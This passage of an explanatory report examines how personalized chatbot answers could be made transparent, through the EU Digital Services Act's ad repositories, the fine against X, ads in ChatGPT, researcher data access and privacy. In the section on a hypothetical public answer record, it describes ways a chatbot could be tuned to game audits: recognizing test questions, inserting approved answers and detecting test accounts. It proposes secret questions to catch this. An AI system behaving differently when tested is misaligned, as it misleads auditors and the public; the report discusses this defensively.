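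There is some evidence that comparing answers informs people. One woman in the dashboard study noticed that the chatbot had not recommended hiking when it took her for a woman, and asked it why. Another participant criticized the model for putting people "in a box", which is not a sign of believing the stereotype. But Chen and colleagues studied how people reacted to the chatbot, and did not test whether seeing different answers changed participants' views of men, women or poor people. The study had only 19 participants, all highly educated, so it can't establish whether the general public would react the same way.

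A safer display would show users the options their answer left out, without saying which group usually gets them. Someone whose mortgage advice covers only expensive lenders could read that many people who ask the same question also hear about ordinary bank loans. This wouldn't suggest that bank loans are for a different kind of person. The display would not reveal discrimination, however, because users couldn't see who normally gets the better advice. Figures for each group would have to appear separately, with the number of answers and the margin of error.

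## What ad libraries disclose, and whether answers could be archived the same way

People would need a place to look up figures on how AI answers differ between groups. Advertising already has such places, called ad libraries. An ad library, or "ad repository" in EU law, is a searchable public archive of the ads a platform has shown. A voter in Lille can use one to read the ads a party aimed at voters in Marseille, without anyone in Marseille having to share their feed.

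### From voluntary archives to Article 39

The first large ad libraries were voluntary. After Russian operatives bought Facebook ads aimed at American voters in 2016, US legislators threatened to regulate political advertising online. Facebook opened an archive of political ads in May 2018, and Twitter and Google followed that summer. Each company decided which ads to include. Facebook's archive included ads about issues such as immigration, while Google's at first covered only ads about candidates. A group could therefore keep its immigration ads out of Google's archive by not naming a candidate.

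Journalists soon began to use the archives. In *News from the ad archive* (2021), Paddy Leerssen and colleagues analysed newspaper stories that drew on Facebook's library and interviewed journalists who had worked with it. Some stories gave an overview of a party's campaign, while others exposed disinformation, hate speech or astroturfing, in which a paid campaign poses as a grassroots movement. But the journalists were very critical of how the library worked. Such stories mainly hold advertisers to account, and readers learn less from them about what Facebook's software did with an ad after somebody bought it.

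The DSA turned the voluntary practice into a duty for the largest services. The threshold is monthly use by 10 percent of the EU population, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Article 39, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, requires these services to archive all their ads, not only political ones. The public must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once and query it through an API. Each ad stays in the archive while the platform shows it and for one year afterwards. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw the ad.

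The required fields, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* sets them out, are:

- the content of the ad, including the product, service or brand and the subject matter
- the person or organization on whose behalf the platform shows the ad
- who paid for it, if that was someone else
- the period in which the platform showed it
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main criteria for including or excluding people
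- the total number of people it reached, with figures for each EU country for the groups it targeted.

The archive must also cover commercial communications, which are posts that users themselves declare to be advertising, such as an influencer's paid recommendation.

The targeting field also helps outsiders check other rules. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling if it uses sensitive data or targets children (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *The EU Digital Services Act*). Someone who sees an ad for a diabetes treatment can't tell whether the advertiser targeted people with diabetes, but the archive entry might show it.

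The fields contain little information about how the platform chose viewers from within the advertiser's audience. If an advertiser aims a job ad at all adults in France, and the platform's software shows it to 90,000 men and 10,000 women, the minimum entry would show that an ad aimed at adults in France reached 100,000 people. Researchers found this kind of skew in Facebook's housing ads by buying ads of their own. An archive would reveal a gender skew only if the platform added a breakdown by gender, as Facebook's library does for some ads.

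### Why the EU fined X

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €35 million was for X's ad repository, €45 million for misleading "verified" checkmarks, and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

X had an ad archive, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) explains why it was nearly useless. Users had to specify one advertiser, one country and one period for each search. They could not search for a word in an ad or for a targeted group, so they had to know already who was advertising. The research organization AI Forensics had traced a disinformation campaign, probably Russian, on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. An expert from the research company CheckFirst told the Commission that equivalent work on X would require better search functions.

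Every search of X's ad library took three minutes and 20 seconds, even when the result was empty. The user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and the report arrived only after exactly 100 checks. When Commission staff sent the 100 checks in quick succession, they got the same report within seconds. At the normal speed, looking up one advertiser in all 27 EU countries, one after another, would take 90 minutes, and looking up 100 advertisers would take 150 hours. X denied that it had slowed the tool deliberately and cited technical constraints.

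Completeness is harder to test, because only X has a full list of its ads. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the Institut des Systèmes Complexes in Paris, instead searched the archive for 250 ads chosen at random from 31,362 that X had shown to a panel of 151 users in France. Only 58 percent were there, mainly because the archive did not return ads from accounts that had since been suspended or deleted. Those accounts may well include the ones researchers most want to examine.

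X objected that the sample was very limited. But a random sample of 250 has a margin of error of only about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain why 42 percent of the ads were missing. The sample's limits are a better reason to doubt that the figure applies to other countries.

Ads also disappeared from the archive over time. On May 7, 2024, a report on one large advertiser in Germany listed more than 260 ads. On June 13, a report for the same advertiser and period was empty, although some of the ads were less than a year old. A test soon after an ad appears can therefore miss the problem. The Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst checked ten ads the day after a user saw them, which the Commission thinks may explain why their accuracy figure differed from Bouchaud's.

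The data users did get were often unusable. Reports linked to each ad instead of including its content, so an advertiser could remove the evidence by deleting the post. The file of commercial communications had at least 161 million entries, but each one seemed to be listed at least 57 times. The API returned an error, even to an account that paid $100 a month.

In its defence, X pointed out that the Commission had issued no guidance on how to build a repository, and that independent auditors had concluded that X complied. These arguments did not prevent the fine, but they suggest that a duty to provide a "searchable and reliable tool" is too vague on its own, because the company can choose how slow and incomplete the tool will be, and an auditor may accept it. A rule for archiving chatbot answers would leave less room for this if it set numbers, such as a maximum response time and a minimum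 share of a random sample that must be in the archive.

Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, observes that researchers without confidential information could in principle have reached the same results as the decision. The public could not read the decision until January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports that the Commission published it only in May.

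### Slow repairs

X has since promised to rebuild its archive. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X would improve search, speed up responses, give more information about each ad and provide access through an API. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* adds that users will be able to filter ads by content and targeting criteria and see the results on the page.

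X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had advised that the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, have also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US government applied in September to join the case on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reports that the EU responded that it was ready to defend the fine. Article 39 has applied to X since August 2023, so the public has waited more than three years for a working archive.

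TikTok settled with the Commission sooner, by making binding commitments. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok will show each ad in full, as it appeared in users' feeds, and update its ad repository faster. Amazon persuaded a court to delay its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but Peers notes that the EU's Court of Justice overturned the delay.

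### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the arrival of ads in 31 European countries in late August. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

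ChatGPT matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to earlier ads. Someone looking for recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. The ad carries a label and appears apart from the answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from health and politics, and from users it knew or predicted to be under 18. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where the current conversation determines which ad a user sees.

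OpenAI will have to publish an ad repository from January 2027 because the EU now classifies ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). In August, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (Euronews, 2026) reported that it was unclear how regulators would approach ads in chatbots.

Article 39 requires an ad archive to state whether an advertiser aimed an ad at particular groups of people, but OpenAI can match an ad in ChatGPT to the topic of a conversation instead. If OpenAI does not count "people who are asking about debt" as a group, the archive could list an ad for an expensive loan without showing that it appeared only in conversations about debt.

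The archive will also leave out the answers beside the ads. If someone in Madrid asks for a cheap meal kit, ChatGPT might recommend three and show an ad for one of them underneath. The archive will contain the ad, the payer, the dates and the reach, but not whether the answer recommended the advertiser or omitted a cheaper rival. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* describes a menu option that lets users bring an ad into the conversation and ask about it. The archive would also omit ChatGPT's reply, even though the ad had prompted it.

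Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence answers. When OpenAI began testing ads, people on the Free plan could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages. An auditor could therefore compare the answers free accounts get with and without ads to see whether displaying an ad changes the answer beside it.

The comparison would miss a preference for advertisers if it affected every user. To find that, the auditor would need to know when a company started advertising and how often ChatGPT recommended it before and after. The repository will provide the dates, but Article 39 does not require anyone to record the recommendations.

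### Where an answer differs from an ad

An archive of answers would need a different design from an ad library. An ad library needs only one entry for an ad that a platform shows 100,000 times, because the ad is the same each time. A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so the archive would record each question and how often the answers to it contain each important point.

Article 39 also requires the sponsor's name so that readers know who is responsible for an ad. The developer is always responsible for an ordinary answer, so naming the developer would add nothing. Readers would learn more from the conditions that produced the answer, such as the model version, the subscription plan, and whether memory and web search were on.

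An archive of answers would also need a substitute for reach, the number of people who saw an ad. Reach helps a regulator decide whether to investigate an ad, but each chatbot answer reaches one person. The nearest equivalent is the number of people who ask roughly the same question, which only the developer can estimate. A wrong answer about the deadline for appealing an eviction matters more if 50,000 people a month ask about it than if 50 do.

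Privacy is the biggest difference between archiving ads and archiving AI answers. Advertisers want an audience, and an ad reveals nothing about a particular viewer, so a library can protect viewers by leaving out their names. AI answers often include the user's personal details, as in "Because you are pregnant and take lithium, ask your doctor first." That answer would be unsafe to publish even without the user's name, and removing the details would make it impossible to judge.

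Finally, an archive of real answers would have the same problem as collections of donated chats, which is that people ask different questions. An answer archive therefore needs fixed questions.

An archive of chatbot answers to fixed questions would be easier to check than an archive of ads. Outsiders needed a panel of users to test X's ad repository, because they could not otherwise know which ads were missing. To check an archive of answers, they could ask the chatbot the same questions and see whether the results match, at least while the same model is in use.

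### A public answer record

These differences suggest an archive built from test questions instead of users' chats. Such a public answer record is hypothetical. Article 39 does not require one, so a first version would probably be voluntary, as the first ad libraries were. It could work like this:

1. An independent body, such as a regulator or a group of universities, chooses perhaps 500 questions on subjects where a poor answer can do damage, including voting, benefits, health, credit and housing.
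2. The same body defines ten invented users. One has no personal information at all. The others represent different groups, with more than one signal for each group, because a name and a stated identity can produce opposite results.
3. Every month, test accounts put each question to the chatbot many times on behalf of each invented user, always in a new chat.
4. Software counts how many answers contain each important point, and people check a sample of its work.
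5. The record publishes the distributions with their margins of error, along with the date, model version, plan, country and language.

Since no real person is behind these chats, the record could publish the full answers too. Other researchers could then look for differences in tone or detail that the software did not count. For the question "What help can I get with my rent?", part of an entry might look like this, with made-up figures:

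| What the chatbot's memory contains | Number of answers | Mention the rent subsidy | Mention the emergency grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 200 | 90% | 62% |
| User is a native speaker of English | 200 | 91% | 60% |
| User is learning English | 200 | 80% | 41% |

A tenant could learn from this table that two kinds of help exist, whatever their own chatbot told them. A journalist could ask the developer why people learning English hear less about either.

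Repeating each question 200 times per invented user would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent. With 20 repetitions, a drop of that size would usually go undetected. Ten invented users, 500 questions and 200 repetitions make a million answers a month. In 2025, AI Watchman paid about five to seven cents for each prompt it sent to GPT-5. At that price, each month would cost roughly $50,000 to $70,000, which a regulator could afford more easily than a volunteer project.

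That price is for an API. Testing the real product would require the developer to provide test accounts without the usual message limits. The developer could instead run the questions itself and let an auditor repeat a random sample of them, but this would give it more opportunity to manipulate the results.

So many comparisons would also produce false alarms. Comparing nine invented users with the one who has no personal information, on 500 questions, gives 4,500 comparisons for a single feature such as refusals. If the chatbot treated everyone alike, about 225 of these comparisons would still show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. The record could correct for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or highlight only the gaps that appear in the same direction two months in a row, since chance alone would produce only about six of these.

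Given the experience with X, users should be able to search for a word, a group or a minimum gap without knowing which question to open. They should also be able to download everything at once. Article 39's one-year limit would be too short, because companies retire old models and nobody can question them afterwards. The record could keep its entries permanently if it contained no personal data.

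The answer record would also help researchers test whether advertising influences ChatGPT's recommendations. They could take the date of a company's first campaign from the ad repository, then check whether ChatGPT began to recommend the company more often after that date. A rise would not prove influence, because a company that starts advertising may get more press coverage at the same time. A rise only in countries where the campaign ran would be more suspicious.

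### What the record would miss

The main weakness of audits with invented users is that they can exaggerate how much answers differ between real users. A public answer record would share this weakness. Volunteers could reduce the problem by asking some of the questions from their own accounts once or twice a year, and the record would publish only totals for the volunteers.

The record would also miss most of a conversation. A tenant whose first answer leaves out the emergency grant might hear about it after a follow-up question. A long conversation might also make the chatbot more flattering. A list of questions written in January would contain nothing about a disease that breaks out in March, so the independent body would need the power to add questions quickly. The record would probably also miss a chatbot that treats a small group badly if nobody had thought to define that group.

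Developers could also tune their chatbots to the list. The crudest method would be software that recognizes a listed question and inserts an approved answer. A developer could also train the model on the questions, or identify the test accounts by how few ordinary chats they have and switch off personalization for them. In a similar case, American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

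Tuning answers to the listed questions can be done in good faith. An employee who sees the table about rent might correct that answer for everyone and consider the problem solved. The record has worked as intended if the correction also improves answers about heating bills and childcare. But if only the rent answer changes, the published figures improve while most people's answers stay the same.

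Secret questions would help to tell these cases apart. The independent body could write a large pool of questions, divide it at random, and publish only one part. Without tuning, the average gap between groups should be about the same in both parts. If *g*ₛ is the average gap on *n* secret questions, *g*ₚ the average on *n* published ones, and *s* the standard deviation of the gaps from question to question, then

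*z* = (*g*ₛ − *g*ₚ) / (*s*√(2/*n*)).

With 250 questions of each kind and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the two average gaps is about 0.9 points. An average gap of 6 points on the secret questions and 2 points on the published ones would give a *z* of about 4.5, which would almost never happen by chance.

A question stops being secret once it reaches the developer's servers. The body would have to publish and replace each question after use, which at 250 a month means 3,000 new questions a year. Running the secret part only twice a year would take 500. Some of those questions should be sent from volunteers' ordinary accounts, which are much harder for a developer to recognize than test accounts.

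## Recommender rules and researcher access

A public answer record would at first depend on companies' goodwill. The DSA already requires the largest platforms and search engines to explain how they choose what people see and to give outsiders access to some of their data. OpenAI will have to do the same for ChatGPT from January 2027. The rules mostly concern recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts, videos or search results.

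| Article | What the company must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms | Everyone |
| 38 | Offer a version that doesn't use profiling | Each user, for their own feed |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Regulators, and later the public |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Regulators, and later the public |
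| 40(3) | Explain its algorithms on request | Regulators |
| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers internal data | Those researchers |
| 40(12) | Give researchers access to public data | Researchers who qualify |

### Parameters and profiling

Under Article 27, as Prighter reproduces it, a platform's terms must name the most significant criteria for suggesting something to a user, explain their relative importance, and state any options for changing them. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of such criteria.

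The terms are the same for everyone. A teenager in Porto and a pensioner in Graz can both read that a video app uses their watch history, but neither learns what the app concluded from it or what the other person sees. The list of parameters is still useful to auditors, who can set up test accounts that differ in one of them.

Article 38 lets users see their own feed without profiling, but not anyone else's profiled feed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that companies should present the two options equally, without nudging users towards profiling. While the option without profiling is on, companies should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user.

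On the EDPB's reading of Article 38, a ChatGPT user who chose the option without profiling could expect ChatGPT to stop building a profile in the background as well as to stop using it in answers. OpenAI might argue that it already meets the requirement by letting users turn memory off, but on this reading that setting would have to stop both.

### Is all of ChatGPT a search engine?

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". On August 31, 2026, the European Commission decided that ChatGPT fits this definition. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it responds to users' prompts "including by searching the web". ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the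 DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Peers notes that breaches can cost a company up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

OpenAI triggered the decision by reporting an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT has more European users than this, because it doesn't always search the web to answer.

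Lawyers disagree about whether the duties also cover answers written without a search. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

The case for reading the DSA narrowly starts from its focus on intermediaries, which pass on other people's content. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University writes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that a generative AI system seems to produce most of its output itself. He leaves open whether the Commission will apply the rules to the whole service or only to the functions that resemble a search engine.

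Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI's risk assessment could include chat, because it must cover the service and "related systems", and the chat function could be one of these. They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. That comparison also supports excluding chat, since it suggests that a designation can cover only part of the product it names.

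Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, go further and argue that ChatGPT does the job of a search engine even without web access, because it answers open-ended questions from what it learned by training on much of the internet. This argument is harder to fit to the definition, which refers to searching websites, because a model doesn't search any websites when it answers from its training. The argument about related systems avoids this problem and reflects how the product works, since a single conversation can contain both answers from web searches and answers from training.

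The outcome would determine how many answers anyone could compare. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46 percent of queries. If that share still held, a narrow reading would exclude more than half of queries. It could also cover only one of the two answers in a comparison. For example, two tenants might ask what help they can get with the rent, and ChatGPT might search the web for one and answer the other from its training. The DSA would then cover only the first answer, even if the second left out a rent subsidy.

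It is also unclear whether Articles 27 and 38 apply to ChatGPT. Article 27 covers "online platforms", a separate category from search engines, so it may not apply. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform, mainly because users can build and share custom versions of it, but the Commission did not designate it as one. Article 38 covers search engines, but only if they use a recommender system. ChatGPT does something similar when it picks three web pages out of hundreds to cite, but when it writes advice about a bereavement from scratch, it has no existing items to rank. Bassini notes that whether this counts as a recommender system could have significant consequences for a business that adapts its responses to users' conversations.

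### Risk assessments and audits

The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks comes closest to requiring a comparison between groups. Those risks include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among them the right to non-discrimination. If ChatGPT gave worse voting information in Romanian than in English, OpenAI would have reason to treat the difference as a risk to elections and as possible discrimination.

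However, the company chooses how to look for such a gap. Articles 34 and 35 don't specify which groups it must compare, how many answers it must collect or how large a difference it must report. A risk assessment could therefore describe bias as a general danger and list the measures against it without giving a figure for any group.

Timing could make these assessments more useful. OpenAI must repeat them every year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on the risks, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. A new kind of memory might qualify, in which case OpenAI could compare answers for different groups with and without it before release. The law firm adds that frequent model updates will make the assessments harder, and that companies have little guidance.

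Recent reports from other companies suggest what to expect. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that child safety dominated this year's reports and that companies now treat generative AI as part of many other risks. Google added risks about people using AI while thinking about suicide and about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir also traced four topics through the reports of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. None of these topics is about whether some groups of users get worse service than others.

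Even a precise number in a risk report can be hard to interpret. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. If OpenAI reported that it had corrected 10,000 biased answers, that number would be hard to interpret too, unless OpenAI also reported how many answers it had checked.

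The yearly audit tests whether a company has met its obligations under the DSA. The auditor has to check whether the terms describe the main parameters correctly (Article 27) and whether users have a working option without profiling (Article 38). A video app could pass both checks while recommending worse health information to people with little education, because neither article requires equal quality.

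These audits have a mixed record. X's auditors accepted the ad repository for which the Commission later fined the company. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, was stricter. It rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, rejecting the company's argument that site-wide age verification would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Pornhub again refused to introduce it, so a bad audit may not change a company's conduct unless the Commission enforces the rule.

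An auditor of ChatGPT could still learn much more than an outside researcher, because the DSA entitles auditors to all relevant data. They could rerun real questions with and without ChatGPT's memory of the user, as OpenAI's staff can. But the first companies were designated in April 2023, and their first audits and risk assessments did not appear until November 2024. On that schedule, ChatGPT's would appear around March 2028.

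### What regulators and researchers can ask for

Regulators can act without waiting for the audit. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* shows that they can order a company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems. The Commission could use this power to ask OpenAI for the results of its name-swapping test, including any it left out of its system cards, but the public would not automatically see the reply.

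Article 40(4) gives independent researchers a similar opportunity. They can apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for data that would help them study a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data they can request, including records of what individual users saw, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. For ChatGPT, the equivalent would be its answers together with the text about the user that the software added to the prompt. This data would reveal differences between users more directly than anything else in the DSA.

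The researchers would still be limited to data the company has recorded, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have to generate the answer a user would have received without a memory about their health. If it had already run that comparison in an A/B test, researchers could ask for the results, but they would have to know or guess that the test existed. Companies must list their available data in catalogues, which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called underdeveloped and highly superficial in a September lecture summarized by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller added that researchers understand the data structures of search engines even less well than those of social media.

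Getting approval is difficult. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organizational barriers, and one early team of applicants faced all three. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe asking, with a colleague, for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably return, and non-public data on how videos spread outside the platform and on posts that users had reported.

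They applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which makes the decision because TikTok's European base is in Ireland, rejected the request in February. The team had failed five of seven requirements. For example, they had not shown that they could keep the data secure, and they had not justified the period they wanted to study. Although they worked full time at two universities, they also hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

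Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for part of this, since they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A large university can do that more easily than a small consumer group. Researchers who want to compare ChatGPT with Google's AI search would need two applications, because each application covers one service.

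By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in mid-September that regulators had approved none. The Irish regulator already handles most large platforms and will probably receive most future requests about ChatGPT too.

In one of the applications, AlgorithmWatch asked in October 2025 for data on AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the organization wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary. In September, AlgorithmWatch had found several summaries stating that Olaf Scholz was still the German chancellor, months after he had left office. It suspects that the summaries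 are taking readers away from the news organizations that produce reliable information.

Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on September 4 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this research. That conflicts with Weller's statement twelve days later, and AlgorithmWatch itself describes making a request but reports no result. Even if the request succeeded, the data would not show whether people get different summaries for the same search, because AlgorithmWatch asked only about visits to websites.

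### Why private answers fall through the gap

Article 40(12) is less demanding because it covers only data that anyone can see. Researchers apply directly to the company. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives the example of a library or API of public posts. Researchers can use such a tool to count how often a false claim about an election appears on a social network.

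Researchers can't use Article 40(12) to obtain ChatGPT's answers from conversations that aren't public, even if the same false claim appears in a million of them. The right covers what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which might include pages describing custom versions of the chatbot and conversations that users have chosen to publish.

Researchers could try a broader interpretation. People can use ChatGPT without an account, so its answers to anonymous visitors are arguably publicly available. If the Commission agreed, OpenAI might have to let qualified researchers collect these answers automatically, which would help them monitor refusals over time and compare languages or countries. The answers would reveal little about memory, because anonymous visitors have no stored history.

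Vetted access is therefore the only DSA route by which independent researchers could examine personalized answers inside the company.

### Publishing the code

Companies can also disclose how a system works by publishing its source code. In March 2023, Twitter, now called X, released much of the code that ranked its main feed. The ranking gave each post a score,

*S* = ∑ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k*, such as liking the post, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that action. Twitter published weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

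Suppose one user has a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 1 percent chance of replying. Counting only those two actions, the post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. For another user with a 2 percent chance of liking it and a 4 percent chance of replying, it scores 0.55, about three times as much. The formula is the same for both users, so the difference comes from the predicted probabilities. Twitter published neither the trained model that produced those probabilities nor the data it had learned from.

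Readers of the code could see that replies counted 27 times as much as likes, but not which posts Democrats or Republicans received or whether the ranking made anyone's feed angrier. Smitha Milli and colleagues had studied the effect on anger in February 2023, a month before the release, by comparing the top posts in hundreds of users' ranked feeds with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order. In the ranked feeds, 62 percent of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feeds.

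Code is better for discovering rules that nobody outside the company would think to test. The code Twitter released contained labels marking whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it soon removed them. The labels gave outsiders good reason to ask whether they affected ranking, but answering that would have taken data on how far those authors' posts spread.

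A chatbot company could publish its system prompt or the model itself. Publishing the model would reveal more than Twitter did, because researchers could test it with invented users, as several studies described earlier did with open-weight models. But the published files would not include the text about each real user.

### Proposals in the United States

The closest American counterpart to Article 38 is the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which Senator John Thune introduced in 2019 and again in 2021. It would have required large internet platforms to tell users when a ranking relied on personal data they had not provided for that purpose, and to let them switch to a version without such data. That version could still have used their search terms and saved preferences.

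For a chatbot, this distinction would be more practical than a ban on all personal data. The chatbot could use the question and probably any custom instructions, since the user wrote both to get a suitable answer. It would have to ignore a memory it had inferred from an old conversation about something else. However, the bill covered software that selects or orders information, so, as with Article 38, it is unclear whether it would apply to text that a model writes. The bill also did not require anyone to publish differences between groups.

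Congress passed neither version. In July 2024 the Senate approved the bill's main provisions 91 to 3 as part of a package on children's online safety, but the House of Representatives did not vote on the package before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in 2022 and 2023, was closer to Article 40. The US National Science Foundation would have reviewed researchers' proposals, and platforms would have had to supply data for those it approved. The bill would also have protected researchers from lawsuits when they used test accounts or collected data donated by users, provided they took care with people's privacy. Outsiders need these methods to compare chatbot answers. But neither version passed, and both defined a platform as a service where users mainly interact with content from other users, a definition that would probably have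 excluded ChatGPT.

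## Protecting privacy while comparing users

Even if there were a legal right to study chatbot answers, comparing them between users would conflict with privacy in two ways. Personalized answers can repeat facts about the person who asked, so publishing them can expose that person. Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to them, which means collecting or guessing traits such as race, religion or illness.

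### What an answer gives away

Wang and colleagues withheld the raw answers from their published data because the answers often used personal details to justify a recommendation, and the team judged that current methods of removing such details protect people too poorly. They published only the recommendations, such as the five films each person got. Other researchers can use these to test whether groups get different films, but not whether one group gets vaguer warnings or more condescending explanations, because that requires the withheld text.

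Removing names isn't enough to protect users' privacy. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, give the example of a ChatGPT memory that records that the user runs a family farm, is 52 years old and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. They changed the identifying details before publishing it, but a neighbour could recognize the user from the original memory even without a name.

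Zaman and Hoque analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Using a language model, they found personal health information in 21 percent of the conversations and in 41 percent of 7,051 memory entries. These figures overstate the problem, because the most common type of memory counted as health information was a person's age, gender or job, mentioned in connection with a health question. The same model rated 82 percent of all memory entries as posing no privacy risk, which must include more than half of the health entries, and 3.6 percent as posing high or extreme risk. In the European and American data that Dash and colleagues studied, 35 percent of participants had something about their health in ChatGPT's memory.

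The Rutgers data also suggest how much personal information automatic cleaning misses. Software had replaced names, places and phone numbers with placeholders before the analysis. The model still reported direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, in 632 conversations, and the name of a particular hospital or doctor in more than 3,000. It may have counted some placeholders by mistake, but an auditor would have to read the chats to check.

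Participants can't reliably protect their privacy by clearing a chatbot's memory before an audit. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika using two invented people whose details were so unusual that a chatbot could only have learned them from earlier chats. The memory visible to users contained about 20 percent fewer details than the chatbots had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five chatbots still disclosed some details. Two invented people are too few for precise estimates, but the result is a good reason to let participants read every answer before submitting it.

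Even bare lists can identify someone. Suppose a chatbot recommends five out of ten possible films, and does the same for cuisines and for haircuts. There are 252 ways to choose five out of ten, so the three lists can combine in about 16 million ways. In a published table of 800 people, almost every row would be unique. A colleague who had seen those three lists on your screen could find your row and read the rest, including your race and which dating apps the chatbot suggested. Real lists overlap more than this, which makes them less identifying. Publishers can avoid the remaining risk by giving each question its own table, with no code linking one person's rows.

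### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

In a lawsuit, OpenAI has had to hand over far more chats than any of the research collections described earlier contain. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to see how ChatGPT had used their articles. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations.

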